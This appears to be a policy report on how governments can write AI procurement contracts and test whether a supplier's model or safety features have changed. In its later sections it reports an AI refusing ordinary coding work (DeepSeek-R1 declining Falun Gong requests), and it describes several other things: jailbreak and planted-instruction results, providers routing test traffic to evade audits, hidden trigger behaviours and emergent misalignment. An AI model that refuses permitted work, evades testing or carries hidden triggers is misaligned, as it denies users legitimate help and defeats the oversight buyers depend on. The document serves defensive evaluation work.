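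The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, which means GSA applies it as policy now and will go through formal rulemaking later. Contracting officers can add such changes to existing contracts, but Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, says they must give the supplier "appropriate consideration", meaning something in return.

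According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers must "maximize" the use of systems developed and run by American operations and protected against foreign government control. They must also disclose, after due diligence, whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's requests or requirements.

Another country could copy the disclosure duty and apply it to changes requested by the US government. Anthropic, for example, would then have to tell a Dutch ministry buying Fable 5 about the cybersecurity classifier of June 2026. The American version may also discourage developers from helping foreign buyers. If the Dutch ministry persuaded a developer to add stricter refusals to the model it sells to everyone, the developer's American resellers might have to report them to GSA as a foreign modification.

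The European Union's model AI clauses, which a group of public buyers updated in March 2025, follow the AI Act. A public body can attach them to a contract to get technical documentation, human oversight, logging and audit rights. The full version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for the rest. Both leave payment, liability, intellectual property and governing law to the main contract. A buyer would rely on those terms if a foreign state ordered changes to a system's safety features.

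British guidance is more general. The 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* advise departments to plan for a system's whole life and avoid depending on one supplier, and the 2025 *AI Playbook* repeats much of this. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for sellers that use AI in their services and sellers that supply an AI system.

| Instrument | Status | Changes to the model | Change ordered by another state |
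|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | In force for US civilian agencies | Notice before new AI features | Silent |
| M-26-04 | In force, with exemptions | Information on how the supplier modified the model | Silent |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Replaced | Early access to a successor; notice of weaker guardrails | Disclosure of changes made to meet non-US rules; ban on foreign AI |
| GSA final clause | In force since 19 October 2026 | 30 days' notice of a material change; 7 days for weaker guardrails | Disclosure of changes made for a foreign government |
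| EU model clauses | Voluntary | Documentation and audit | Silent |
| British guidance | Advisory | Planning for the system's whole life | Silent |
| Australian model clauses | Voluntary | Oversight and records | Silent |

Even the GSA clause mainly covers disclosure. It gives the buyer no guarantee that the old behaviour will return, and no money for a replacement if it doesn't. The model wording below is meant to fill those gaps, but a lawyer would have to adapt it to national law.

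### A schedule of safety features

> Schedule 1 describes the safety features of the service on the acceptance date. The supplier shall not loosen, tighten or remove any of them, or add others, except as this contract allows.

The schedule should cover every layer: the version of the weights, the classifiers, the standing instructions, the account checks and the usage policy. For each, it should give examples of requests the service must answer and those it must block. A welfare office might require the model to discuss a claimant's depression when summarising a disability claim, and to refuse advice on methods of self-harm. An army cyber unit might list the kinds of software flaw the model must analyse.

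Suppliers will reasonably resist publishing a classifier's exact rules, because attackers could use them. The buyer doesn't need the rules if it has the examples and the results of its acceptance tests. The costs on both sides are mostly staff time.

A clause on changes to safety features usually fails because it is vague. If the schedule promises "industry-leading safeguards", the supplier can change almost anything without breaching the clause. A long list of example behaviours is better, but it will still miss any that nobody thought of before signing.

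### Pinning a version and fixing it

Version pinning gives the buyer a right to keep using one fixed version until it accepts another.

> The supplier shall keep the accepted version available for at least 12 months. "Version" includes the weights, classifiers and standing instructions listed in Schedule 1.

The second sentence is necessary because developers often let customers select a dated version of a model, but doing so may fix only the weights. Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier without releasing a new model, so a customer that had fixed only the weights would still have received the change.

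Keeping an old version running ties up chips that the developer could use for newer models, so the developer will charge for it or offer to do it for a shorter period. If the government runs licensed weights on its own machines, keeping the old version costs the developer very little.

A pinned version also keeps its flaws, so the contract needs an exception for urgent fixes, written narrowly enough that the supplier can't use it to make other changes.

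> The supplier may make an urgent change without the buyer's consent only to stop a serious, specific danger. It shall make the smallest effective change, tell the buyer within 24 hours, and keep the previous version available for testing. If the buyer has not accepted the change within 30 days, the supplier shall restore the previous version or offer another fix, or the buyer may end the contract without penalty.

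Under this rule the supplier should change a classifier before it changes the weights, because changes to a classifier are easier to reverse. An urgent change should only make the service stricter, since it's hard to think of an emergency in which a supplier would have to loosen a safety feature before asking the customer.

The cybersecurity classifier of June 2026 would have been a good test of these terms. A welfare office could have accepted the new classifier the same day. An army cyber unit could have compared both versions and asked to keep the old one on a closed network, where outsiders couldn't exploit the bypass that the new one was meant to stop. But if the US government had made the new classifier a condition of supply, Anthropic could not have offered the old one, and the unit's only remaining right would have been to end the contract.

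A buyer that runs its own copy can refuse a fix. If it does, a named official should record the reason, and the supplier shouldn't be liable for harm that the fix would have prevented.

### Notice of changes and government orders

> The supplier shall give 30 days' notice of any planned change that could alter a result in Schedule 1, and shall give the buyer access to the new version throughout that period.

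The notice period matches GSA's final clause, which requires 30 days' notice of a material change such as adding or replacing a model. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), when an outside developer retires a model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing of it and use best efforts to provide access to the successor.

The March draft gave agencies a better chance to test. It asked contractors to make reasonable efforts to run the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. A buyer should ask for those periods, because it can't learn much from notice of a model it can't yet use.

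FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA's separate seven-day rule covers a change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or degrades performance. The rule doesn't expressly mention stricter guardrails. If a model starts refusing more cyber work, the supplier could argue that it is performing as intended, even if an army unit can no longer do its job with it. Tying notice to the results in the schedule avoids that argument.

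Developers reasonably object that they change their services all the time. ACT (2026), a trade group for app developers, asked GSA to replace its absolute "material change" wording with a standard based on risk. Buyers would not benefit from forty notices a week either, and a threshold based on test results would eliminate most of them. The notices should go to a named position rather than a shared inbox.

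Orders from governments need a separate term.

> If any government requires or asks the supplier to change, restrict or withdraw the service in a way that affects the buyer, the supplier shall tell the buyer within 24 hours unless the law forbids it, in which case the supplier shall seek permission to do so.

The words "or asks" extend the clause to informal pressure of the kind that led OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Developers talk to their own governments constantly, and few would agree to report every conversation, so the duty to report covers only requests that affect this buyer. A developer may still be reluctant to tell a foreign ministry about a discussion with its own government, and a secrecy order would bar it from doing so.

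### Rollback, testing and audit

> For 90 days after any change, the supplier shall restore the previous version within two working days of the buyer's request.

A rollback right lets a buyer that accepted a new version too quickly return to the old one. The supplier has to keep the old version ready and some computing power free. The right may be useless if the old version has a serious flaw, or if the buyer has already adapted its own software to the new one. Officials should therefore practise a rollback once before they need it.

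> The buyer may test the live service at any time, with questions it need not disclose. The supplier shall not suspend an account because of authorised tests.

GSA's March draft let the government run its own automated tests on the live system and counted the test questions and methods as government data. The final clause keeps a right to automated assessments. Keeping the questions secret is useful because a developer that knows them can train a model to answer them well. The second sentence of the wording is needed because a test of refusals has to include dangerous-looking requests, and the developer's monitoring may close the account that sends them.

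An audit goes further because the auditor can read the supplier's internal record of changes. A developer with thousands of customers can't host a separate audit team for each, but it could accept one annual audit that several governments share. However, an auditor who finds a secret order may be under the same duty of silence as the company.

### Intellectual property and custody of the weights

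The GSA clause divides intellectual property sensibly. The government owns its prompts, the model's answers and anything the supplier builds specially for it, and the supplier keeps the underlying model. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that the supplier can also keep general improvements that don't reveal or derive from government data.

Armed forces often want more because they have previously bought systems without the rights they needed. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 report by US government auditors, who found that the army and air force lacked the technical data rights to change how they maintained some weapons, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. In its 2025 guide to buying AI, the Pentagon accordingly tells officials to plan for the rights to maintain and upgrade a system.

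Congress may strengthen the Pentagon's default rights. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the July versions of the annual defence bill. The House text would automatically apply "government purpose rights" to technical data and software unless a contractor proved otherwise. These rights broadly let the government use and share material for its own purposes. The Senate text would cover only noncommercial products and services, which would exclude most general AI models.

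Legal rights of this kind achieve less for a model on the developer's servers than for an aircraft. A ministry with the right to modify a model can't do so without the weights. Even the "irrevocable" licence in GSA's drafts only prevents the supplier from cancelling the permission, so an agency with a valid licence could still lose the service.

Escrow tries to solve this by placing a copy with a third party.

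> The supplier shall deposit the weights, classifiers and operating software with [agent] in the buyer's country and update the deposit with each accepted version. The agent shall release them to the buyer if the service stops for more than 14 days for any reason.

Companies have used escrow for ordinary software for decades, usually to protect customers if a supplier goes bankrupt. A leading AI developer would probably refuse to deposit its model weights in escrow, or demand a very high price for doing so, because it would worry about theft as much as it does when a government asks to hold a copy.

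Export law is the other obstacle. The supplier may need a licence to deposit the weights abroad, and an order like that of June 2026 also covers transfers within a foreign country, so an agent with business in the United States might refuse to release them. The buyer also needs enough hardware to run the model, and should have the agent prove once a year that the deposit works. The buyer could more realistically ask for an older model. A year-old version would still write decent benefit letters, and its developer has less to lose from a leak.

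### Exit help and refunds

> Every three months, the supplier shall give the buyer a complete copy of the buyer's data, prompts, settings and logs in an open format. For six months after the contract ends for any reason, the supplier shall help the buyer move to another system, so far as the law allows.

Most contracts provide help with moving to another system only at the end, when an export order may already prevent the developer's staff from giving it. Quarterly copies of the data avoid this problem and cost the supplier little. The March GSA draft set a useful standard for these copies by requiring that exported data have enough structure for another system to rebuild it.

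Custom versions are harder to move. If the supplier has trained a closed model further for the tax authority, the custom version won't run without the original model. GSA's final clause also requires the supplier to delete such custom weights when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. A government should keep the training examples and test questions, which it can reuse with a different model.

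> If the supplier restricts or withdraws the service, or changes it without the buyer's acceptance, the buyer may end the contract at once. The supplier shall refund fees for the unused period and pay the buyer's reasonable switching costs up to 25% of the annual price. This applies even if a government ordered the change.

Suppose a ministry pays $12 million for a year in advance and loses the model after three months. It would get back $9 million, plus up to $3 million (25% of the price) towards switching costs. The 25% limit comes from GSA, which caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at that share of the affected purchase order. GSA's cap applies when the agency ends a contract because of the supplier's failure, so a supplier will object to paying the same because of a foreign state's order that it opposed. A fair compromise might be the full refund and half the switching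 costs.

The refund clause fails if the supplier can't pay. A large developer could probably absorb one refund, but an order that affects every foreign customer would bring all their claims at once. A small reseller might go bankrupt, which is a reason for the buyer to pay monthly.

### Cloud hosts and integrators

Many governments have no contract with the developer. They buy from a software company that gets the model from a cloud company, which gets it from the developer. A flow-down term requires the main contractor to put the same duties into its own contracts with suppliers.

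> The contractor shall ensure that every company that can change, restrict or withdraw the model accepts the same duties, and shall give the buyer the right to enforce them directly.

GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for anyone who supplied the AI. In June, GSA wrote separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers, which Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) describes as a four-tier structure. The final clause applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia executive Bruce Andrews had argued for that approach, saying that obligations should follow the data and "not the model's authorship".

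Basing contract terms on who handles government data works well for privacy but badly for safety features. A developer that delivers weights to a disconnected military network may never handle government data, but it still decides how the next version will behave. The template wording therefore applies to whoever has the power to change the AI model.

Open-weight models need an exception from flow-down duties. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, told GSA that these duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. It was probably right, because a developer that publishes weights may not know who has downloaded them. GSA exempted fully open models, whose developers also publish their code and data, from its terms on foreign control but left open-weight models covered. A buyer would do better to require the contractor to check the downloaded files and record any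 changes it makes to them.

The burden of flow-down terms falls mostly on the integrator, which has to make promises to the ministry that a much larger developer may refuse to make to the integrator. If the integrator signs anyway, the ministry can sue it but has no more control over the model. Officials should ask to see the relevant pages of the developer's contract before they sign their own.

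### When a supplier has to obey

A contract will not make a developer defy its own government for long. If that government orders a change to a safety feature, the developer will usually obey and then argue that the law excuses it from its promises to the buyer.

A vendor that breaks its contract because a foreign state ordered it to change a safety feature will usually have two arguments for being excused. Most contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent performance, and many of these clauses list acts of government. The general law may also excuse a promise that has become illegal to keep. In the United States, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, treats an order from a domestic or foreign government as a possible excuse.

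Governing law and the place of performance can affect whether a foreign government's order excuses a party from performing a contract. In 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets, including money in the foreign branches of American banks. Libyan Arab Foreign Bank had about $131 million with the London branch of Bankers Trust, which refused to pay because of the order. The High Court in London ruled in 1987 that Bankers Trust had to pay, because English law governed the London account and paying in London broke no English law.

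A government can strengthen its position by choosing its own law and courts in the contract and, where possible, requiring the supplier to perform in the government's country. This is another reason to prefer local hosting or licensed weights. If the developer provides the service from Virginia, a court is more likely to accept that the US order made performance illegal in the place where it was required. A judge can also order a bank to pay money much more easily than make engineers in California restore a model.

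The contract should therefore concentrate on duties that a supplier can still carry out after it obeys.

> A government order may excuse the supplier from providing the service, but the supplier must still refund fees, return data and give any notice that the law allows.

American procurement law has a stronger rule for a different problem. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause requires a contractor to continue "diligently" with its work during a disagreement, which commercial contracts seldom require. Another government could copy this clause to stop a developer from suspending service during a dispute over the developer's usage policy, but the clause would not protect that government against an order from the US government.

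Secrecy makes all these terms harder to use, because the buyer may not know that the supplier has received an order. As a partial solution, the supplier can regularly issue a statement, often called a warrant canary, that it has received no order. If the statements stop, the buyer is alerted that the supplier may have received one.

> On the first working day of each month, the supplier shall state whether it can confirm that no government has required a change affecting the buyer. If it doesn't confirm this, the buyer may retest the service and end the contract without asking why.

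Apple tried something similar in 2013, when it stated that it had never received an order under one section of the Patriot Act. The statement disappeared from later reports. The US government had meanwhile changed its rules on what companies could publish, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Apple had received an order or just rewritten the report.

A canary may also be illegal. Since 2015 it has been an offence in Australia to reveal whether a certain kind of warrant for journalists' data exists. American courts haven't settled whether the government could make a company keep publishing a false statement. An AI supplier that constantly adjusts its models after talking to officials could never honestly sign a broad statement, so the buyer would learn nothing from its absence. The statement has to be about required changes to this buyer's service.

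An exit right based on the model's behaviour is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on anyone revealing an order.

> If the service fails the agreed tests in Schedule 1 on two runs within five working days, the buyer may suspend payment, require a rollback or end the contract, whatever the cause.

If the contract lets the buyer leave when the system fails tests for changed behaviour, the buyer can leave even if the supplier obeys a secrecy order. The parties have to agree in advance how to measure changed behaviour, and the tests could miss a narrow hidden change. Suppliers will worry that a government might use a trivial failure to escape a contract it regrets. Requiring two failed test runs and allowing a short period for repair before the buyer can leave should deal with most of that worry.

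The buyer can give the supplier a reason to protect continuity before anything goes wrong by paying monthly in arrears and holding back perhaps 10% until the end of each year, to be released if the service has remained available and unchanged. Australia's certification scheme for government data hosting similarly relies on financial penalties or incentives to limit the government's costs if a provider's ownership or control changes. A developer with money at stake still won't break the law, but it may apply sooner for an export licence that covers its government customers.

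All these terms make a government a less attractive customer. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI companies about selling to the Pentagon. They preferred flexible, negotiated contracts that were quick to sign over fixed requirements unlike anything in the commercial market. If the world's largest military buyer has trouble attracting AI companies, a mid-sized country that presents thirty pages of unusual clauses may receive no bids.

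Such a country should use its bargaining power to get the terms that cost the seller least and still work after an order: refunds, quarterly data copies, the right to test, and the right to exit based on the results. Pinning and rollback are worth paying for where an army or a tax authority needs consistent behaviour. The country should first drop its demand for escrow of the newest model, since the seller will charge the most for it and an export order may block the release anyway.

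## Testing whether safety features have changed

The right to leave a contract when a model's behaviour changes is of little use unless the buyer can show the change. Developers don't always announce changes, and sometimes don't know about them. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the company reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the model kept the same name, so users couldn't tell which version they had. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, list other cases from 2025. Rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok on X three times. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone found them, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to one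 model.

Ordinary IT monitoring misses changes to safety features because the service keeps running and returns no errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends monitoring the model's answers, for example their length and similarity to earlier ones. An agency can log both cheaply every day. But neither would show that the model had started answering one rare kind of dangerous request, so the agency also has to send it such requests.

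### A baseline and a secret test set

Testing starts at acceptance, when officials send the model a set of requests and store every answer with the date, version, settings and account. They should access the model the same way staff do. If a welfare office uses the model through a reseller's software, a test on the developer's own service could miss a change the reseller made.

The examples in the contract's schedule can form the core of the test set. The set needs requests that the service must block and requests that it must answer, because an order may loosen a safety feature or tighten it. A set of only dangerous requests would have made the cybersecurity classifier of June 2026 look like a pure improvement, because it would not have included the harmless coding work that the classifier began to flag.

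The most useful test requests are those the model only just accepts or refuses, because a request that every version refuses can't reveal a change. The test set should also cover every language the staff use, because a model's answers can differ between languages. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English.

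The buyer should write its own test questions and keep them secret, because results on published tests tend to overstate a product's abilities. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that, on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public, it performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier.

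On a hosted service, though, a question stops being secret once testers send it, because the developer's servers then have a copy. Testers can instead write twice as many questions as they need, use a randomly chosen half at acceptance, and keep the other half for a later round. The two sets of results remain comparable because the split is random. Repeating some of the old questions is still useful, since it shows exactly which answers have changed.

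Monthly testing is probably enough for most offices, with an extra round after every notice from the supplier and after any news of a government order. Software can do the first scoring, but it is often a language model itself. If that model is hosted, it may change too, and the testers won't know which of the two models changed. Scoring with an open-weight model stored on the buyer's own machines avoids that problem. The choice of scorer also matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which the measured rate of bad behaviour shifted substantially when different scorers rated identical answers.

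Reviewers should then read every answer whose score has changed, plus a sample of the rest. At least one reviewer should know the work the AI is used for. A benefits officer, for example, can tell a legitimate request from a suspicious one much better than a software tester can.

Few agencies could do all this alone. In the United States, CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help GSA test models for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the work will include guidelines for assessing models before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. In a smaller country, one national team could run the tests while each ministry writes its own questions.

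### How many requests are enough

Suppose the model wrongly permitted 1% of dangerous requests at acceptance, and the buyer wants to know if that rate rises to 3%. It has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is the 5% level, which means that one round in 20 will give a false alarm when nothing has changed, with 80% power, which means that the test will catch a real rise of that size four times in five. The number of requests needed in each round is roughly

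n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen level and power. With rates of 1% and 3% the formula gives about 765, and a slightly more careful version gives about 770. The buyer needs that many at acceptance and again in each later round. It would expect to see about eight wrongly permitted requests in the first round and about 23 after the change.

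| Change in the error rate | Requests per round |
|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | about 285 |
| 5% to 10% | about 435 |
| 1% to 3% | about 770 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,320 |

The same calculation applies to wrongly refused requests, so a buyer that wants to detect a rise from 1% to 3% in either type of error needs about 1,540 requests per round. The computing costs little, but one person spending two minutes on each answer would need more than three working days to read 770 of them, so it helps to have software sort the answers first.

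An overall rate can hide a large change in one subject. Suppose the 770 dangerous requests are divided equally among ten subjects, and an order makes the model answer 21% of the requests on one of them. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 3%, a change the test will miss one time in five. But among that subject's 77 requests, the number answered rises from about one to about 16, an increase that would be obvious. Testers should therefore also check each subject separately, although this will produce a few more false alarms.

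False alarms matter when a test result can end a contract. The contract wording suggested earlier requires two failed runs, which reduces the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 1% if both runs are compared with the same baseline.

A model that passes 300 out of 300 tests could still have a true failure rate close to 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. When a model fails no tests, dividing three by the number of tests gives an approximate upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence. An agency that sends this model a million requests a month could therefore get up to about 10,000 bad answers.

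Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 requests, 10,000 random tests have only about a 10% chance of showing it even once. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 tests.

All of these figures assume that the test requests are independent and resemble the real work. Fifty versions of the same question provide less evidence than fifty different questions. NIST argues in its AI 800-3 report that evaluators get more valid results if they state their statistical model explicitly. Officials have even more reason to do this when their figures may be used in a contract dispute.

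### Detecting an altered or substituted model

Researchers have developed a kind of test that requires fewer resources and checks whether a service still runs the same model. Most of them were concerned with commercial fraud, in which a company that rents out a large model can save money by secretly running a smaller or more compressed one while the customer sees only text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared text from a trusted copy of the model with text from the service. They asked each to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, about ten times per snippet. Their statistical test counts how often two continuations have the same word or word fragment in the same position. If texts from the same source match each other clearly more often than they match texts from the other source, the models probably differ. In simulations, the test typically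 caught compression or hidden watermarking 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, they ran it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar per check, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

A buyer of a closed model has no trusted copy to test against, but it can compare the service's current answers with earlier ones, which is another reason to store them.

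Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, were less optimistic. The text classifiers they trained to tell a model from its compressed version did no better than chance. They also found that the test used by Gao and colleagues was weak on smaller models, and that it failed on larger ones when the provider used the compressed model for only a fifth of requests. Asking the model its name didn't help much either, because a line in the system prompt usually made it give a false one.

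Two methods from 2026 do much better, at least against a provider that isn't trying to hide changes. Chauvin and colleagues look for "border inputs", prompts for which the model gives almost equal probability to two first words. With the randomness setting at its lowest, a model starts its answer to most prompts with the same word every time, but on border inputs the first word varies. Even a tiny change to the weights makes one of the two words stop appearing. They monitored 53 commercial services this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, showing that it had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. Checking a service every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. However, they included only cheap models and couldn't find border inputs on about a fifth of the services they searched.

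*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that tells language models apart by how they answer when asked to choose at random. Models are bad at this, and each tends to give particular answers when asked to pick a number, letter or colour. The test asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the pattern of answers with a stored one. It detected almost all of the 240 possible substitutions among 16 recent models, including those between models from the same developer. The estimated cost was no more than five cents per test for each of the four models priced. A ministry that gets a model through a reseller could use the test to compare the reseller's service with the developer's own.

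The main problem with both methods is that harmless changes can also set them off. Miao and colleagues found that for some models, a small change to the settings or the system prompt triggered an alarm. Providers also change their hardware and software constantly. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the code OpenAI attached to each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Even the dated versions, which customers treat as fixed, returned between 37 and 163 different codes. Most of that variation may have come from different machines running the same weights, but customers had no way to check, and OpenAI is now phasing the code out.

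These tests are also poor at detecting changes to classifiers. A question about favourite colours will never trigger a cybersecurity classifier, so the developer could replace the classifier without affecting the result. A buyer should run a fingerprint test every day because it is cheap, and if it raises an alarm, run the full monthly round of dangerous and legitimate requests early. The monthly round should go ahead even if there is no alarm.

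### Hardware attestation

A buyer can detect some changes if the hardware reports what it is running. Some recent chips, including Nvidia's, have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's operator can't inspect or alter. When the service starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded there and signs it with a protected key. The buyer compares that hash with the one it recorded at acceptance. If the developer has changed the software or weights inside the sealed area, the two hashes won't match.

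This check works even if the developer is under a secrecy order. If the developer obeys by changing the model and saying nothing, the hash will still change. If it stops providing the signed reports, the buyer will know to retest.

Attestation proves that particular software and weights produced an answer, but not that they are or ever were safe. It also doesn't cover anything that runs outside the sealed area, which may include the classifiers, the account checks and the program that routes each request to a model. A buyer should ask for the classifiers to run inside it. Cai and colleagues add that the buyer needs to know what software the hash stands for, so the provider has to use components that outsiders can inspect.

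The slowdown seems acceptable. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced about 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to start each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis are more worried about the engineering, because large AI services don't yet have the key-management system that attestation would need. The developer also has to agree to attestation, and a mid-sized country may not be able to insist on it.

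A further weakness for a government worried about foreign compulsion is that it has to trust a chip maker that is probably American. In principle, the US government could press Nvidia as well as Anthropic. That would be a much bigger step than a quiet request to one developer, because it would put every customer's trust in the chips at risk.

### Why a narrow change may spread

An order may concern a single subject, such as help with a certain kind of weapon. If the developer only changes a classifier, a welfare ministry's letters to claimants are probably unaffected. Retraining the model is more likely to affect them because it alters weights that the model uses for everything.

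In 2025 researchers reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes later experiments that produced it by training models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

Nobody is sure why it happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* sets out the main explanations. Narrow training may strengthen a bad "persona" already in the model, or the model may infer from the examples what intentions it is supposed to have. Some researchers think the training process itself is the cause.

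Later attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein that found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open-weight models, mainly the largest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct the model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length, and the quick correction disappeared when the lengths were made equal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour is broad but uneven, so a model may seem fine on one test question and not on the next.

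The effect is therefore real but hard to predict, and it's unclear how far it applies to government orders. These experiments used examples of harmful behaviour. A developer ordered to remove refusals might instead use lawful, carefully explained examples of military work, which should do less damage if the explanation based on inferred intentions is right. But a developer working in a hurry and under protest might not be very careful. After any retraining, the buyer should repeat the whole test set, including tests on subjects the change wasn't meant to affect.

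The spread also helps testers, because a developer would find it hard to retrain a model on one subject without leaving some trace elsewhere. Gao and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on computer code and could usually detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia articles, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese models are the best available evidence of how state influence affects AI in practice, because China's content rules are public and anyone can test the open-weight models.

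CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, comparing three of them with four American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert them from their task.

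Only the first of these findings suggests Chinese state influence. Weak resistance to tricks and hijacking more likely means that DeepSeek spent less on security, though an army should worry about this weakness just as much.

CAISI has interests of its own. It is part of the US Commerce Department, which issued the export order of June 2026 and whose secretary announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and a buyer can repeat many of them on the open weights. But CAISI's instructions are to look for foreign influence in the models of America's adversaries, so a foreign ministry will have to run its own tests, or find another tester, to learn whether the US government has influenced an American model.

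In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike looked for a less obvious effect, on work unrelated to politics. It gave the downloaded DeepSeek-R1 model 50 programming tasks and varied only a phrase about who the code was for. The model did each task five times under each of 121 variations. A second language model graded the code for security flaws, and its judgements were 91% accurate in a check against a human expert on 85 answers.

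With no such phrase, 19% of the programs had serious flaws. When CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The model wrote 250 programs for each variation, so the number with serious flaws rose from about 48 to 68. A gap that big would appear by chance in roughly one of every 30 comparisons, and CrowdStrike made about 120, so the Tibet figure alone would be weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly worse code.

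In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 often drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning, then replied that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals must have come from training. A safety feature was wrongly refusing ordinary work, which a test set made only of dangerous requests would not have found.

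CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. It suggests that training on the official line may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this carried over into the code it writes, as in emergent misalignment. This explanation is plausible but unproven. If it's true, a state could damage a model's work in areas its officials never considered, without the state or the developer knowing.

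Testers can also find state influence where there is none. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave a DeepSeek model more than 400 scenarios of international crisis and found that it tended to prefer escalation. Google's Gemini and a small Llama model had similar preferences, so the preference alone is not evidence of Chinese state influence. Any test for foreign influence needs to compare models from several countries.

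Evidence conflicts on whether further training removes Chinese influence from a model. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's psychological defence agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it. By contrast, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but a model researchers had derived from it said there was. The result probably depends on how each team retrained the model. A ministry that buys a "national" model with a Chinese base should test the finished product and not rely on the reputation of either the base or the institute that adapted it.

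### Behaviour that testing can miss

Testing cannot rule out a well-hidden behaviour. A provider can try to recognise test requests and send them to the old model, while all other requests go to the new one. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of questions can defeat a provider that has tuned its service against those questions. The buyer can make this harder by sending test requests from ordinary staff accounts, at ordinary times, mixed in with real work. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes a similar approach, using prompts that look like normal traffic. Its method only suits open-weight models on someone else's servers, because the buyer needs its own copy of the model for comparison.

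A model's weights can also hide a behaviour that appears only in response to a certain phrase or situation. Dangerous behaviour can become hidden this way by accident. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, three methods that developers use to reduce emergent misalignment left some of it behind, and it reappeared in particular contexts, including some harmless ones. Someone hiding a behaviour deliberately could choose a trigger that no tester would guess, such as the name of one warship. Attestation wouldn't detect the behaviour if it was already there when the government accepted the model, because the hash would still match.

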